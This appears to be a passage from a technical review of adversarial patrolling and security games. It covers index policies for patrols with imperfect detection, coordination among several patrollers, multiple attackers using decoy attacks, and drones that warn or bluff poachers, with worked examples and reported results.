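Another way to score a place is to ask what a visit now would add to the visits that will follow anyway. Lin and colleagues assume that the patroller will later visit each place at a certain rate, which they take from a lower-bound calculation like the one in step 1. The score is then

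πq × (attacks under way now − attacks that later visits would catch).

The factor q appears because a visit now catches only a fraction q of the attacks under way, and it makes later visits unnecessary only for those attacks. A place therefore scores low if the patroller will return soon and attacks there last long enough to be caught then.

The later visits can come at random moments or at fixed intervals. The method with fixed intervals took less time to compute and was among the best in the tests. Lin and colleagues recommend computing one patrol with fixed intervals and another with the second index, then keeping the one with the smaller loss.

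### Attackers who choose the place

Calculating the index requires the attack odds, but a strategic attacker chooses them. The index of a long-neglected place is πpq times the average attack time, so for fixed odds a low q gives the patroller less reason to visit. But a low q also makes the place a better target, which raises p.

If places have the same value and attack time, the patroller has to make attacks equally likely to fail everywhere, so a place with a lower q always gets more visits. With one-turn attacks, for example, the thicket should get two thirds of the visits when the attacker can choose where to attack, but none when the odds of attack are fixed and equal. A place worth much less than the others might get no visits.

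Lin and colleagues find a strategy by building a list of patrol cycles and letting the patroller choose one at random. The list starts with cycles that stay at a single place, one that covers the whole map and several that each favour one place. It then grows by a method much like the double oracle for security alerts. In each round, the index method computes a good cycle against the current attack odds. The 2013 version changed these odds only slightly in each round and often produced cycles it already had.

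For three-turn attacks on the clearing and the thicket, the calculated best strategy is to repeat the cycle clearing, thicket, thicket with probability 0.83 and to stay in the thicket with probability 0.17. The attacker then escapes 34% of the time at either place. If the patroller always repeated the cycle, the attacker would choose the thicket and escape 36% of the time.

This assumes that the attacker can't watch the patroller. If it could see which cycle the patroller had drawn, it would strike the clearing whenever the patroller stayed in the thicket, and would escape 47% of the time overall. Against a watching attacker, always repeating the three-turn cycle is better than the random mix, because a three-turn attack on a given place meets the same number of visits no matter when it starts. Lin and colleagues leave for future work the case where attackers survey the area first.

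### How close the index patrols come

Lin and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 random cases for each type and size of map. The values of q ranged from 0.4 to 1, and the most valuable place was worth at most three times as much as the least valuable. The table gives the average excess over the lowest possible loss, and the average time in seconds for the index method and the exact solution. These are the largest maps of each type that they solved exactly:

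| Map | Excess, fixed odds | Time, index / exact | Excess, strategic attacker | Time, index / exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 places | 0.42% | 0.2 / 166 | 0.11% | 1.8 / 396 |
| Hexagonal grid, 7 places | 0.50% | 0.4 / 260 | 0.56% | 4.8 / 593 |
| Line, 9 places | 0.27% | 2.7 / 57 | 0.76% | 22 / 103 |
| Random tree, 9 places | 0.31% | 1.8 / 218 | 1.00% | 15 / 540 |
| Circle, 9 places | 0.69% | 1.8 / 136 | 1.08% | 13 / 224 |

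The worst cases were not much worse. On circles of nine places, the excess was above roughly 2% in only one case in ten.

For maps of ten places with fixed odds, Lin and colleagues could compare the index patrols only with a lower bound. The average excess over that bound ranged from 1.9% on fully connected maps to 3.8% on lines, and each patrol took less than six seconds to compute. They think more than half of this gap is due to the bound, because on smaller maps the bound was further from the optimum than the patrols were. They expect the method to work for up to 20 places, but report results only for up to ten.

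The tests don't show how much a planner gains by taking q into account, because they include no patrol designed for perfect detection. The closest comparison is in the 2013 paper, which assumes perfect detection. With six places, patrols that went back and forth along a line or around a circle missed about 20% more attacks than the best patrol, while the index patrols were within 0.5% of it. The clearing-and-thicket example suggests that ignoring q can increase missed attacks by much less than 20% when visits are already well spread.

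### Sites far apart

In these models every move takes one turn. The 2013 paper suggests representing a longer trip by adding, along the way, dummy places that have no value. This also works when the patroller can overlook attacks, but the dummy places also appear in the visit histories and make the exact problem larger.

*Searching and Patrolling Dispersed Locations*, a doctoral thesis by Mellor (2024), includes travel times directly and allows for overlooking. One chapter concerns a search for a single object hidden before the search begins. Without travel times, the best rule is to search wherever the chance of finding the object per minute is highest. That chance is multiplied by 1 − q after each failed search of a place. With travel times, returning to a place after leaving it also takes time. Mellor derives an index that includes these times, but a searcher who follows it still tends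 to leave places too soon, and further steps are needed to improve the route.

*Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a searcher with a fixed time budget and a stationary target never needs to return to a place it has left. A patroller does need to return, because new attacks can begin after it leaves.

Mellor's patrol chapter is the basis of the 2026 paper by Mellor and colleagues on attacks with no deadline. The model accounts for overlooking with a detection rate, which can differ between sites. A rate of 1 per hour gives the 63% chance of detection per hour used earlier, and a rate of 2 gives 86%. The patroller wants to keep the average time to discovery low at the worst-protected site.

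If travel took no time, each site should get a share of the search effort inversely proportional to its detection rate. The same pattern appeared with strategic attackers and one-turn attacks, where the thicket got twice as many visits as the clearing. For three sites with detection rates of 1, 1 and 2 per hour, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, and the average time to discovery is 2.5 hours.

Travel changes each site's share of search time only slightly in the paper's example, where the three sites are an hour apart. On the best tour that visits each site once, the patrol searches the two harder sites for 2.3 hours each and the easier one for 1.3 hours. The easier site gets 22% of the search time, and discovery takes 4.7 hours on average. The algorithm finds these times by fixing the total search time per tour and shifting time towards the site where discovery takes longest, until discovery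 takes equally long at all three. It then repeats this for different totals.

The position of a site also affects how much searching it needs. Suppose the same three sites lie in a row, an hour apart, with the easier one at an end. The patroller can search each site on the way out and again on the way back, which Mellor and colleagues call a sweep. The best sweep gives the harder site at the other end 2.8 hours per round trip and the equally hard middle site 2.3 hours, because the patroller passes the middle site twice. Discovery takes 5.05 hours on average, compared with 5.31 if the patroller searches each site only once per round trip. Mellor and colleagues prove that the best sweep beats the best single-visit tour on every line of three or more sites.

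Neither kind of tour is always best. In one example, attacks are equally hard to detect at four sites, which form two pairs that are far apart. A patroller who visits all four in turn takes 21.4 hours on average to discover an attack. Visiting both sites in a pair twice before crossing to the other pair cuts the average to 16.5 hours. When sites are clustered, a planner should therefore test a few tours that repeat visits within each cluster.

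## Several patrollers and several attackers

A planner with a larger budget can add patrollers, and an attacker can bring accomplices. Basilico and colleagues studied teams of patrollers in a 2017 conference paper, which grew out of the 2016 preprint *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems*. In their model, alarms never miss an attack or sound falsely, but may not show which target is under attack. With such alarms, patrollers do best to wait at posts, just as a single patroller does. The planner must decide how many posts to use, where to put them, and where each patroller goes when an alarm sounds.

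### The fewest posts that reach everything

Basilico and colleagues start from the minimum requirement that every target have a patroller close enough to reach it within its attack time. This ensures only that no target is out of reach. In the small layout, A — B — w — C, one patroller at B meets the requirement. But with a single siren, that patroller can't save both A and C, and the attacker gains 0.23. With a second patroller at C, the first can always run to A, and the attacker gains 0.

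Finding the fewest posts is a set cover problem. The planner lists the targets that a patroller at each point could reach in time, then looks for the fewest points whose lists together include every target. The problem is log-APX-complete, which roughly means that, unless P = NP, the best guarantee a fast method can give on general maps worsens with the logarithm of the number of targets. On maps of up to 500 targets, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the point reaching the most uncovered targets came within 5% of the optimum on average. An exact integer program also solved maps of that size within an hour.

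For trees, a fast exact method works from the tips inwards and puts off placing each patroller for as long as possible. In the small layout, it might start at C, where an attack takes two turns. A post for C can be at most two steps away, so when the method reaches B it has to place a patroller there, and that patroller also covers A. For a loop, the planner cuts it open at each edge in turn, solves the resulting lines and keeps the best answer. The printed algorithm omits the step of adding a patroller at the last point if some targets are still uncovered when it gets there.

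### Planning together and drawing together

Basilico and colleagues compare three degrees of coordination. With full coordination, a control room draws one plan for the whole team and radios the orders. With partial coordination, the planner sets the route probabilities for all the patrollers together, but each patroller draws its own route, as units keeping radio silence might. With no coordination, each patroller responds as if it were alone.

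Suppose two patrollers wait at B in the small layout, with one siren for all three targets. If each responds as it would alone, it runs to A with probability 10/13, so the attacker strikes C and gains 0.3 × (10/13)², or about 0.18, which is only slightly less than against one patroller. If the planner instead sends one patroller to A and the other to C, the attacker gains 0, and the patrollers don't need a radio.

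A shared draw helps when there are too few patrollers to cover everything. Suppose three targets are each worth 1, and each patroller can save any one of them, but only one. By calculation, the attacker's value is:

| Patrollers | No coordination | Joint plan, separate draws | Joint plan, shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

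With a shared draw, two patrollers always save two different targets. With separate draws, the best plan is for one to go to the first target with probability 0.62 and the other to go to the third with the same probability. Each goes to the second target the rest of the time, so they sometimes both go there.

In this example, adding a third patroller without coordination helps slightly more than fully coordinating two. But three patrollers who divide the work in a simple way save everything, while even four who don't divide it leave the attacker 0.20. A planner should therefore divide the work before hiring more patrollers.

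### Computing the team's response

With full coordination, the linear program for one patroller still applies, but each route becomes a joint plan with one route per patroller. Four patrollers with 100 routes each have 100 million joint plans. Some best strategy still uses no more plans than there are targets, as with one patroller, so the algorithm generates plans only as needed. It repeatedly adds the joint plan that does best against the attacker's current probabilities, much as in the double-oracle method for security alerts.

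Finding that plan is NP-hard even if the planner already has a list of each patroller's possible routes, because choosing one route for each patroller is another covering problem. But a fast local search can guarantee a plan with at least 63% of the best possible score, because a route adds less when other patrollers already cover some of its targets.

Partial coordination is harder to compute. If cᵢ(t) is the probability that patroller i saves target t, the planner minimizes g subject to

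π(t) × ∏ᵢ (1 − cᵢ(t)) ≤ g for every target t.

The number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of patrollers, but the product makes the problem nonlinear. The answer can be irrational, as with the 0.38 in the table, which is (3 − √5)/2. Basilico and colleagues calculate that one general method would need about 10¹⁸ iterations for two patrollers with ten actions each, even if the planner accepted an error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They instead use a global optimization program, which gives an upper limit on how far its answer is from the best one. With no coordination, the planner solves a separate linear program for each patroller.

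### Tests with up to 120 targets

Basilico and colleagues consulted the Italian police and generated random maps meant to resemble cities where patrols wait at police stations. The maps had 20 to 120 targets, attack times of 3 to 5 turns and the same alarm signal for every target. The patrol team had the minimum number of patrollers, and each method had a one-hour time limit.

Full coordination reached the exact optimum on maps of up to 60 targets, and partial coordination did so on maps of up to 40. Approximate versions scored above 99% of the optimum. Partial coordination did almost as well as full coordination, and it did better on maps of 100 targets because the search for a fully coordinated strategy ran out of time. Basilico and colleagues describe a lack of coordination as "extremely inefficient". On these maps, then, a joint plan mattered much more than radio communication, although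 they warn that this doesn't hold for games in general.

The preprint reports that coordination helped most on maps with more than 100 targets. Larger maps also had more patrollers who could reach the same target, which probably explains the result, since patrollers with no targets in common have nothing to coordinate.

The preprint also tests larger teams, with up to five patrollers at each of four posts on maps of 80 targets. Coordination still raised the score, and full coordination took only slightly longer to compute than partial coordination. But this test compares teams of the same size, so it doesn't show how much each extra patroller added. A planner can work that out for a particular site by re-solving the problem with one more patroller.

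### A first attack as a decoy

De Nittis and Gatti give the attacker several accomplices in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, which uses the 2015 Paris attacks as its motivating example. There is one patroller, and each target has its own perfect alarm. The patroller first chooses a post. In each turn, the attacker sees where the patroller is and either waits or strikes one or more targets. The patroller then hears the alarms and moves one step or stays. Each accomplice can strike only once, and the defender loses the total value of the targets that fall.

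In the small layout, a patroller at B stops any lone attacker. Now suppose there are two attackers, and the first strikes C. If the patroller goes to C, it catches the first attacker, but the second strikes A as soon as the patroller reaches C, and gains 1. If the patroller stays at B, it loses C, worth 0.3, but can still save A or B. If it answers the alarm with probability r, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.7r. This is the same loss as with false alarms at C, but here the attackers create the diversion instead of waiting for a false alarm. The patroller should therefore ignore the alarm at C, even though it is certainly real.

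The attackers could also gain 0.3 by striking A and C at the same time, since no patroller can save both. They could still do this if a better lock on A gave the patroller time to get back from C. On other maps, striking in sequence gains more than striking together. De Nittis and Gatti describe two targets that each take four turns to attack, with the patroller waiting at one of them. The patroller can save both if the attackers strike together, but it loses one if they strike the other target first and then strike the target where it was waiting as soon as it takes a step.

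Even when the patroller should respond to an alarm, the shortest path may be wrong. In another of their examples, the first target is three steps away and takes five turns to attack. If the patroller takes the shortest path, a well-timed second attack makes it lose one of the two targets. A four-step path lets it save both, no matter when the second attack comes.

### Planning for a known number of attacks

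For two attacks, De Nittis and Gatti find the best response with a table that has a row for each point on the map and a column for each turn since the first attack. For each entry, the algorithm finds the most damaging second attack if the patroller is at that point on that turn. When two paths lead to the same entry, it keeps the one with the smaller worst-case loss so far. It then compares the best path to the first target with staying put. Repeating this for every first target and every post takes time proportional to at most the fifth power of the number of points.

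For any fixed number of attacks k, the running time remains polynomial in the number of map points n, but the number of subproblems can grow roughly as n^(k²). With 20 points and three attacks, that is about 500 billion subproblems, so the general method is of little practical use for more than two attacks.

If the number of attacks can grow with the map, the problem is NP-hard, even on trees and even if all the attacks come at once. Suppose ten exact alarms sound together. The patroller needs one route that reaches all ten targets in time, which is the same problem as finding a covering route through ten targets that share one alarm. Exact alarms therefore don't make the response easy to compute when there are many attackers.

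### Guessing the number of attackers

The patroller seldom knows whether a first attacker has accomplices. In the small layout, suppose an attacker at C has an accomplice with probability ρ. The patroller loses ρ on average by answering the alarm and 0.3 by ignoring it, so it should answer only if ρ is below 0.3. It loses 0.7 more than with the right response if it wrongly assumes that the attacker is alone, and 0.3 more if it wrongly assumes an accomplice.

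De Nittis and Gatti prove that, in general, the defender can lose a lot by expecting too few attackers or too many. Each unexpected attacker can make it lose almost the full value of another target. Expecting too many can be just as harmful, because the patroller may let real attacks succeed while it waits for others that never come.

They also look for rules that don't require guessing the number of attackers, k. No deterministic rule can guarantee more than 1/(k − 1) of the score that a defender who knew k would get. They then try tossing a coin at each alarm to decide whether to answer it. Their formula for this rule has one term too many. By the corrected formula, on the one family of maps they consider, a defender using the coin gets at least 75% of the informed defender's score against three attackers, 50% against five and 22% against ten, compared with deterministic limits of 50%,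 25% and 11%. The paper contains no simulations, and these results don't show how well the coin would do on other maps.

### When catching an intruder takes a robot away

When a team of robots patrols a perimeter, a first attack can weaken its defense against a second. In Sless Lin and colleagues' game, the robot that finds an intruder has to stay and deal with it, and the others spread out to close the gap. A second intruder tries to get in while they are moving. The attacker knows the patrol strategy but has to choose the places and times of both attacks in advance.

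One of their examples has seven robots, 12 segments apart, and an attack that takes 8 turns. The robot that stays behind must at first guard eight nearby segments that no other robot can reach in time. The quickest way to regroup moves no robot more than five segments, but it is predictable and leaves some segments unguarded long enough for an attack to succeed.

If the defender knows exactly when the second attack will come, the robots can detect it with probability 1/2. If the defender knows only a range of possible times, the guaranteed detection probability is between 1/4 and 1/2. A plan that works well for one attack time can be useless for another. In the example, a plan designed for an immediate second attack catches it half the time, but never catches one that starts 12 turns later at the right segment.

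If the second attack could come at any time, every fixed regrouping time leaves a moment when some segment is certain to be unguarded. The robots therefore have to randomize both the regrouping time and their paths. In tests on ten settings with three to eight robots, this kept detection at the weakest segment at 88–98% of its level during normal patrol. The shortest regrouping time still had the highest probability of being chosen.

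Permanently losing a robot can matter more than the regrouping. In the seven-robot example, the probability of detection at the weakest segment during normal patrol falls from 0.15 to 0.05 when the team loses one robot. A planner who expects a second attack should therefore consider sending someone other than a patrolling robot to deal with the first intruder.

### Teams whose sensors fail

The only detection error in these models is the location uncertainty in Basilico and colleagues' team model. De Nittis and Gatti leave missed and false alarms to future work.

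Some later work on teams accounts for missed detections. *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (2020) trains drones and rangers to patrol together when the drones can miss an attacker. In *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (2022), patrollers can move to a neighbouring place when nobody has detected anything, which gives them another chance to find an attacker the sensors missed. The tests use one attacker, but the method could handle several if only the way it scores strategies were changed.

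With enough patrollers, a planner does not have to rely on alarms. In the small layout, one patroller can alternate between A and B while another stays at C. By calculation, they stop every attack, however many alarms fail and however many attackers come, because neither has to leave its part of the line. This works only if a patroller can deal with an intruder immediately and never overlooks one.

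## Drones and cameras that can warn off intruders

A drone usually costs less than another ranger. It can't physically stop a poacher, but it can call rangers who are close enough to respond, and it can switch on its lights to warn the poacher off. Air Shepherd, a conservation group, flies drones with thermal cameras over South African parks at night to do both. A warning can work even when no ranger is near, so the defender has a reason to bluff, but poachers will ignore the lights if the defender bluffs too often.

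### How often the defender can bluff

*Strategic Coordination of Human Patrollers and Mobile Sensors with Signaling* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) models this choice with drones that never miss an attacker. The defender places rangers and drones at random, with probabilities that the attacker knows. The attacker picks a target and goes there. If a ranger is there, the attacker is caught at once. If a drone is there, the attacker sees it and whether its lights are on, and then attacks or leaves. An attack under a drone fails if a ranger is close enough to respond. If the attacker leaves, both sides score 0.

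In the paper's example, eight equally valuable areas form a ring. A successful attack gives the attacker a payoff of 1.25 and the defender −5. A failed attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. The defender puts its one ranger in a random area, with two drones on each side. An attacker who finds a drone therefore knows that the ranger is in an adjacent area with probability 1/2. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, so the attacker attacks.

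Now suppose the drone always lights up when a ranger is near, and also lights up with probability b when no ranger is near. Let r be the probability that a ranger is near, w the attacker's gain from success and c its loss from failure. The attacker leaves when it sees the lights if

(1 − r) × b × w ≤ r × c, which means b ≤ rc / ((1 − r)w).

In the ring, the limit is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, so the defender can bluff four times out of five when no ranger is near, and an attacker who knows this still does no better by attacking. The defender scores −4.25 on average with the ranger alone, −2.75 with drones that only call the ranger, and −2 with drones that also warn.

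Planners should keep the rate of bluffing below the limit. By calculation, bluffing 75% of the time lowers the score only from −2 to −2.06, but bluffing 81% of the time makes every warning worthless and lowers the score to −2.75. The limit also depends on what the attacker believes about the rangers. If the attacker thinks a ranger is near only 45% of the time, the limit falls to about 65%.

Bluffing doesn't help in the small layout from the earlier sections because an attacker caught there loses nothing (c is 0). Xu and colleagues note that warnings never help in a zero-sum game. An attacker at the bluffing limit expects 0 from ignoring a warning, so in a zero-sum game the defender also expects 0, the same as if the attacker leaves. In the ring, by contrast, the defender would lose 1.67 on average from an attack after a warning.

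The defender must also stick to its chosen bluffing rate. Once an attacker is under a drone with no ranger near, the defender would always prefer to switch on the lights, and an attacker who expected that would ignore them. Xu and colleagues argue that the drone's software commits the defender to the rate, and that poachers can learn it by testing the drones and sharing what they find. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that the defender also needs commitment in a game where signaling lowers its payoff, because it would otherwise sometimes gain by changing its planned signal. *STARDIS* (2026) uses signaling with commitment to protect satellites from cyberattacks.

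### How often drone video misses people

Drones fell well short of perfect detection in two experiments in the same Tanzanian woodland. For *Detecting 'poachers' with drones* (2019), Hambrecht, Brown and colleagues flew drones over 10 to 20 volunteers at heights of 70 and 100 metres. Thermal cameras detected people more often than ordinary cameras. People were harder to find in the thermal images when they were under dense canopy or farther from the centre of the image, and detection also depended on who examined the footage. More overlap between images would make people near the edges easier to find, but it requires more flights.

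*An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting 'Poacher' Detection with Drones* (Doull, Chalmers and colleagues, 2021) compared detection software with five untrained volunteers on the same 1,400 images. The software detected people with probability 0.558 and raised nearly five times as many false detections as the volunteers. Among people whom a trained eye could have identified, the volunteers missed 2.5 times as many as the software.

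These rates are for single images. A drone takes many images as it passes, so it may miss fewer people per flight, but someone under thick canopy could stay hidden in all of them. A poacher who knows about the drones will prefer thick canopy. A planner should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each type of vegetation.

### Adding missed poachers and misread warnings

Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *To Signal or Not To Signal*, add both kinds of error to the 2018 game. A drone misses an attacker beneath it with probability α, the same for every drone. The attacker may also take a lit drone for a dark one, or fail to see a drone at all, but it never sees lights that are off. The model leaves out false detections, on the grounds that a person can check the video. The game runs as follows:

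1. The defender fixes the probabilities of all placements, moves and warnings, then draws a placement.
2. The attacker, who knows the probabilities but not the draw, goes to a target.
3. If a drone is there, it detects the attacker with probability 1 − α.
4. The drone lights up or stays dark. The probability can depend on whether it has detected the attacker and on where the rangers are.
5. If a drone has detected the attacker, any ranger next to it responds. If nobody has detected anything, each ranger moves to a neighbouring target chosen in advance.
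6. The attacker sees lights, a dark drone or nothing, possibly by mistake, and either attacks or leaves.

The extra check in step 5, for attackers whom the drones have missed, was not in the 2018 game.

Warnings must satisfy the same condition as before, but the defender now has to count the cases with no detection too. After a detection, let D₁ be the probability that the drone lights up and a ranger comes, and D₀ the probability that it lights up and no ranger comes. Let N₁ and N₀ be the same probabilities when the drone has missed the attacker. If the attacker sees the lights correctly, it leaves when

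[(1 − α)D₀ + αN₀] × w ≤ [(1 − α)D₁ + αN₁] × c.

The left side is the attacker's expected gain from bluffs, and the right side is its expected loss to rangers. A second constraint requires attacking under a dark drone to be worth at least as much as leaving, so that the attacker responds to each signal as the planner assumed.

### When to warn after detecting nothing

The ring shows how missed detections change the warnings. Suppose the drones miss 30% of attackers and the starting positions stay the same. If nobody detects anything, the ranger checks one of the two neighbouring areas at random. By calculation, the defender's average scores are:

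| Plan, with 30% of attackers missed | Defender's score |
|---|---|
| Ranger alone | −4.25 |
| Drones call the ranger but never warn | −3.20 |
| Warnings designed for perfect detection | −2.68 |
| Same warnings, and the ranger checks a neighbouring area | −2.45 |
| As above, with warnings also where the ranger is about to check | −2.34 |

In the last plan, a drone lights up whenever the ranger is coming, even if it has detected nothing. These extra warnings are true, so when a drone detects an attacker with no ranger near, the defender can bluff 97% of the time instead of 80%.

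Sometimes a drone should also warn when it has detected nothing and no ranger is coming. Bondi and colleagues give an example with a ranger at a central place, three places around it and two drones. A successful attack gives the attacker 2 and the defender −5, while a failed one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 0. With perfect detection, the defender can deter every attack by putting drones at two of the outer places and having the ranger check the third.

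If the drones miss half of all attackers, the same plan gives the defender a score of −2.5. A better plan moves one drone at random between two places and varies where the ranger goes. At one of these places, the drone warns after every detection and whenever the ranger is coming to check. It also warns in 70% of the remaining cases, when it has detected nothing and nobody is coming. The attacker doesn't know whether the drone has detected it, so it can't tell these bluffs from real warnings. This plan raises the defender's score to about −0.42. The attacker gains equally from attacking any of the three outer places, and the score assumes it picks the one best for the defender. Warning slightly less often at that place would make it the attacker's first choice.

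### When the attacker misreads the lights

Misread warnings often make a plan less effective without changing it. Suppose the drones in the ring detect everyone, but attackers mistake a lit drone for a dark one 30% of the time. An attacker who sees the lights faces the same odds as before, so the bluffing limit is still 80%. The defender's calculated score falls from −2 to about −2.23 because some attackers no longer leave.

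Bondi and colleagues prove that ignoring the chance that attackers misread warnings can increase the defender's loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, lit drones almost always look dark. A plan that expects attackers to leave only when they see lights therefore deters hardly anyone, and the defender loses about M/2 on average, where M is the loss from a successful attack. A better plan makes dark drones a deterrent too. It keeps drones without rangers nearby dark nearly all the time and lights those with rangers nearby. Almost all the drones then look dark, so the attacker can't tell which ones have a ranger nearby. The chance of capture is just high enough to make the attacker leave, and the defender's average loss falls to about 1.

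They also prove, by the same imitation argument as for missed alarms, that a higher miss rate α can never help a defender who plans for it. For a defender who ignores missed detections, they state that the loss can be at least α times the damage from the worst attack, but the example in their proof gives a loss of only 2.08, while the formula gives 2.5.

### Computing the plan

As in the general model of false alarms, the planner solves a separate program for each target the attacker might choose and keeps the best result. Here the programs are linear.

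Each program can be very large. A target can hold a ranger, a drone or nothing, and the planner must also track whether a ranger is near and whether one is due to check. This gives six possible states per target, so ten targets have up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations, although many are impossible with the available staff. If the attacker can misread signals, the planner must also consider up to eight ways the attacker might respond to them. Xu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when detection is perfect and the game is zero-sum.

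GUARDSS, the solver from Bondi and colleagues, reduces computation in two ways. Like the method for fully coordinated teams, it adds placements only as needed, finding each with an integer program. It also quickly computes an upper limit for each target and skips targets that can't beat the best plan so far.

In tests on random maps, the full linear programs took more than an hour with 16 targets, while GUARDSS handled up to 80. When it started from a well-chosen set of placements, it solved 13 of 40 maps with 90 or 100 targets within an hour.

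*Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* later compared this version of GUARDSS with exact solutions on 30 small games. GUARDSS found the best plan on all six sparse maps but on only six of the 24 denser ones. The paper's own evolutionary method maintains a pool of 200 candidate plans, combines and alters them at random, and mostly keeps the better ones. It rarely found the best plan, but on the denser maps it came closer on average than GUARDSS. Across 342 games, GUARDSS did best on 92% of sparse maps, and the evolutionary method did best on 62% to 70% of denser maps, depending on the type. GUARDSS is probably the better first choice when rangers can reach only a few neighbouring places.

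### What the simulations found

Bondi and colleagues tested how much ignoring errors hurts the defender on maps with ten targets, one ranger and three drones. As the chance of a detection error, α, rose from 0 to 0.9, the defender's result worsened by 12% with GUARDSS and by 210% with a plan that assumed perfect detection. Raising the chance of misreading a signal over the same range had a much smaller effect, worsening the result by 1% with GUARDSS and by 18% with the other plan.

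When plans assumed perfect detection, attackers exploited them by going where the drones were. The target they chose had a drone with probability 0.68, compared with 0.19 under GUARDSS. The planner can avoid this without knowing α exactly, because an estimate that was off by 0.1 or 0.2 usually changed the defender's result by no more than 5% or 6%.

Drones are worth buying only if they detect enough intruders. On maps with 15 targets, adding two or three drones to three rangers was better than adding a fourth ranger when the drones' miss rate, α, was 0.3. There was no clear difference at 0.5, and the extra ranger was better at 0.8. The software tested by Doull and colleagues missed 44% of people per image, which is close to the rate at which the two options are equal. In the 2018 simulations, which assumed perfect detection, a mix of drones and rangers was better than spending the whole budget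 on seven rangers, even when a ranger cost only as much as three drones.

Bondi and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a map of ten likely poaching spots in a real park, with three drones, one ranger and an α of 0.3. GUARDSS did better than both random placement and using no drones. A plan that ignored missed detections did worse than using no drones.

Bondi and colleagues had deployed a drone with a thermal camera and automatic detection in South Africa, but they tested the plans for placing drones and giving warnings only in simulation. They also estimated the targets' values from ivory prices, tourism income and a poaching fine. At the most valuable spot, the attacker gains 400 from success and loses only 20 if caught. By the credibility formula, rangers would have to back up at least 95% of the warnings there, compared with 56% in the ring. Higher fines would therefore let rangers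 bluff more often.

All these results assume that attackers know the bluffing rate and calculate correctly. Real poachers might trust the lights too much or stop trusting them after a single bluff. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) uses experiments with human subjects to study warnings for attackers who are not fully rational.

### Learning to place, patrol and warn together

In GUARDSS, rangers make at most one move after the attack begins. *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* extends the game to a whole patrol. Three drones and two rangers move around a grid, and each drone can warn an attacker, call the rangers or do neither. A drone can fail to detect an attacker, and its warnings can go unnoticed.

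The method, CombSGPO, first trains neural networks to patrol from random starting positions. It then trains two more networks against each other, one to choose the defender's starting positions and one to choose the attackers'. On a 15 × 15 grid with one attacker and no errors, the defender scored −5.5, compared with −14.1 when it started from positions chosen by GUARDSS. CombSGPO took about 10 minutes to compute a plan, while GUARDSS took 80. But the comparison used only GUARDSS's starting positions, not its warnings, so it doesn't show which method warns better.

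The drones learned to warn attackers the rangers were too far away to catch. When they had detected nobody for some time, they often began to call rangers or issue warnings constantly, perhaps to make up for missed detections. In most settings, they signalled as often with a 75% miss rate as with perfect detection.

It is unclear whether these warnings would work on poachers who notice how often the warnings are bluffs. The simulated attackers learned where to start, but then moved by a fixed rule based on animal density and the defender's starting positions. The rule did not make them less likely to heed warnings when rangers seldom followed up.

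The evolutionary paper tests a version of CombSGPO adapted to the GUARDSS game, which has a single reaction move. This version was not the best method in any of the 342 games. On maps made of dense clusters, it averaged −341, compared with −54 for the evolutionary method. The adaptation replaced the patrol that CombSGPO was designed for, so these results are weak evidence about the original.

### Drone games in 2026

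Several papers from 2026 study other limits on drones. *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* (Zhang, Liang and Liu, 2026) allows for both false alarms and missed detections in the search for a moving target, and gives conditions under which a search strategy is certain to find the target eventually. That guarantee is not enough for a patroller, which has to find the attacker before the attack ends.

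In Kim and Goppert (2026), *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization*, the drone is the intruder, and the defender slides sensors along the walls of buildings to detect it. Their method made detection four times as likely as random placement did, although random placement is easy to beat. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) uses guard drones against attacking ones, but assumes the defender always knows where every drone is.

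*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) considers a patrol drone that has to return to its base to recharge, leaving the targets unprotected. The attacker can't see the drone's battery level but can guess from its movements when it will leave. Recharging at unpredictable times might therefore help protect the targets, much as hiding whether a ranger is near does.

Mareddy tested a 5 × 5 grid with four targets far from the base. Attacks took three turns, and a perfect alarm identified the target under attack. Against a worst-case attacker, a drone that followed a simple rule stopped no attacks when its battery lasted 12 moves or fewer, 25% when it lasted 20, and about 70% when it lasted 28 or more.

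A drone trained by self-play with the same 20-move battery stopped about 87% of attacks in one run. The attacker was learning at the same time and was probably much weaker than a worst-case attacker, so the two figures aren't comparable. Mareddy has not yet reported whether attackers learn to strike while the drone recharges, or whether the drone learns to conceal its departure times.

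## Computing and testing a patrol strategy

Covering cycles and index policies each suit certain kinds of site. For other sites, a planner can use a general solver, a program that takes a map with its target values, attack times and detection probabilities and searches for a good patrol. Solvers that use gradient methods suit a known map and a patrol that never ends. *Synthesizing Resilient Strategies for Infinite-Horizon Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which extends the gradient approach to several patrollers, reports that learning methods have shown no particular advantage in this setting. Deep reinforcement learning suits a patrol of limited length on which the patroller may come across clues such as footprints. Neither approach guarantees the best patrol, so the planner has to test the result.

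### Patrols with a small memory

A patroller that chooses each move from its position alone can do badly, but a strategy that depends on several past moves quickly becomes impractical to compute. A finite-memory patrol is a compromise in which the patroller remembers one small number and chooses its next move based on that number and its position. The strategy gives the probability of each combination of next position and new value of the number.

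On the line X–Y–Z from the section on missed alarms, two memory values at Y are enough. A patroller coming from X arrives at Y with the value 1 and continues to Z, while one coming from Z arrives with the value 2 and continues to X. The planner doesn't have to assign these meanings, because the solver determines what information is useful to store.

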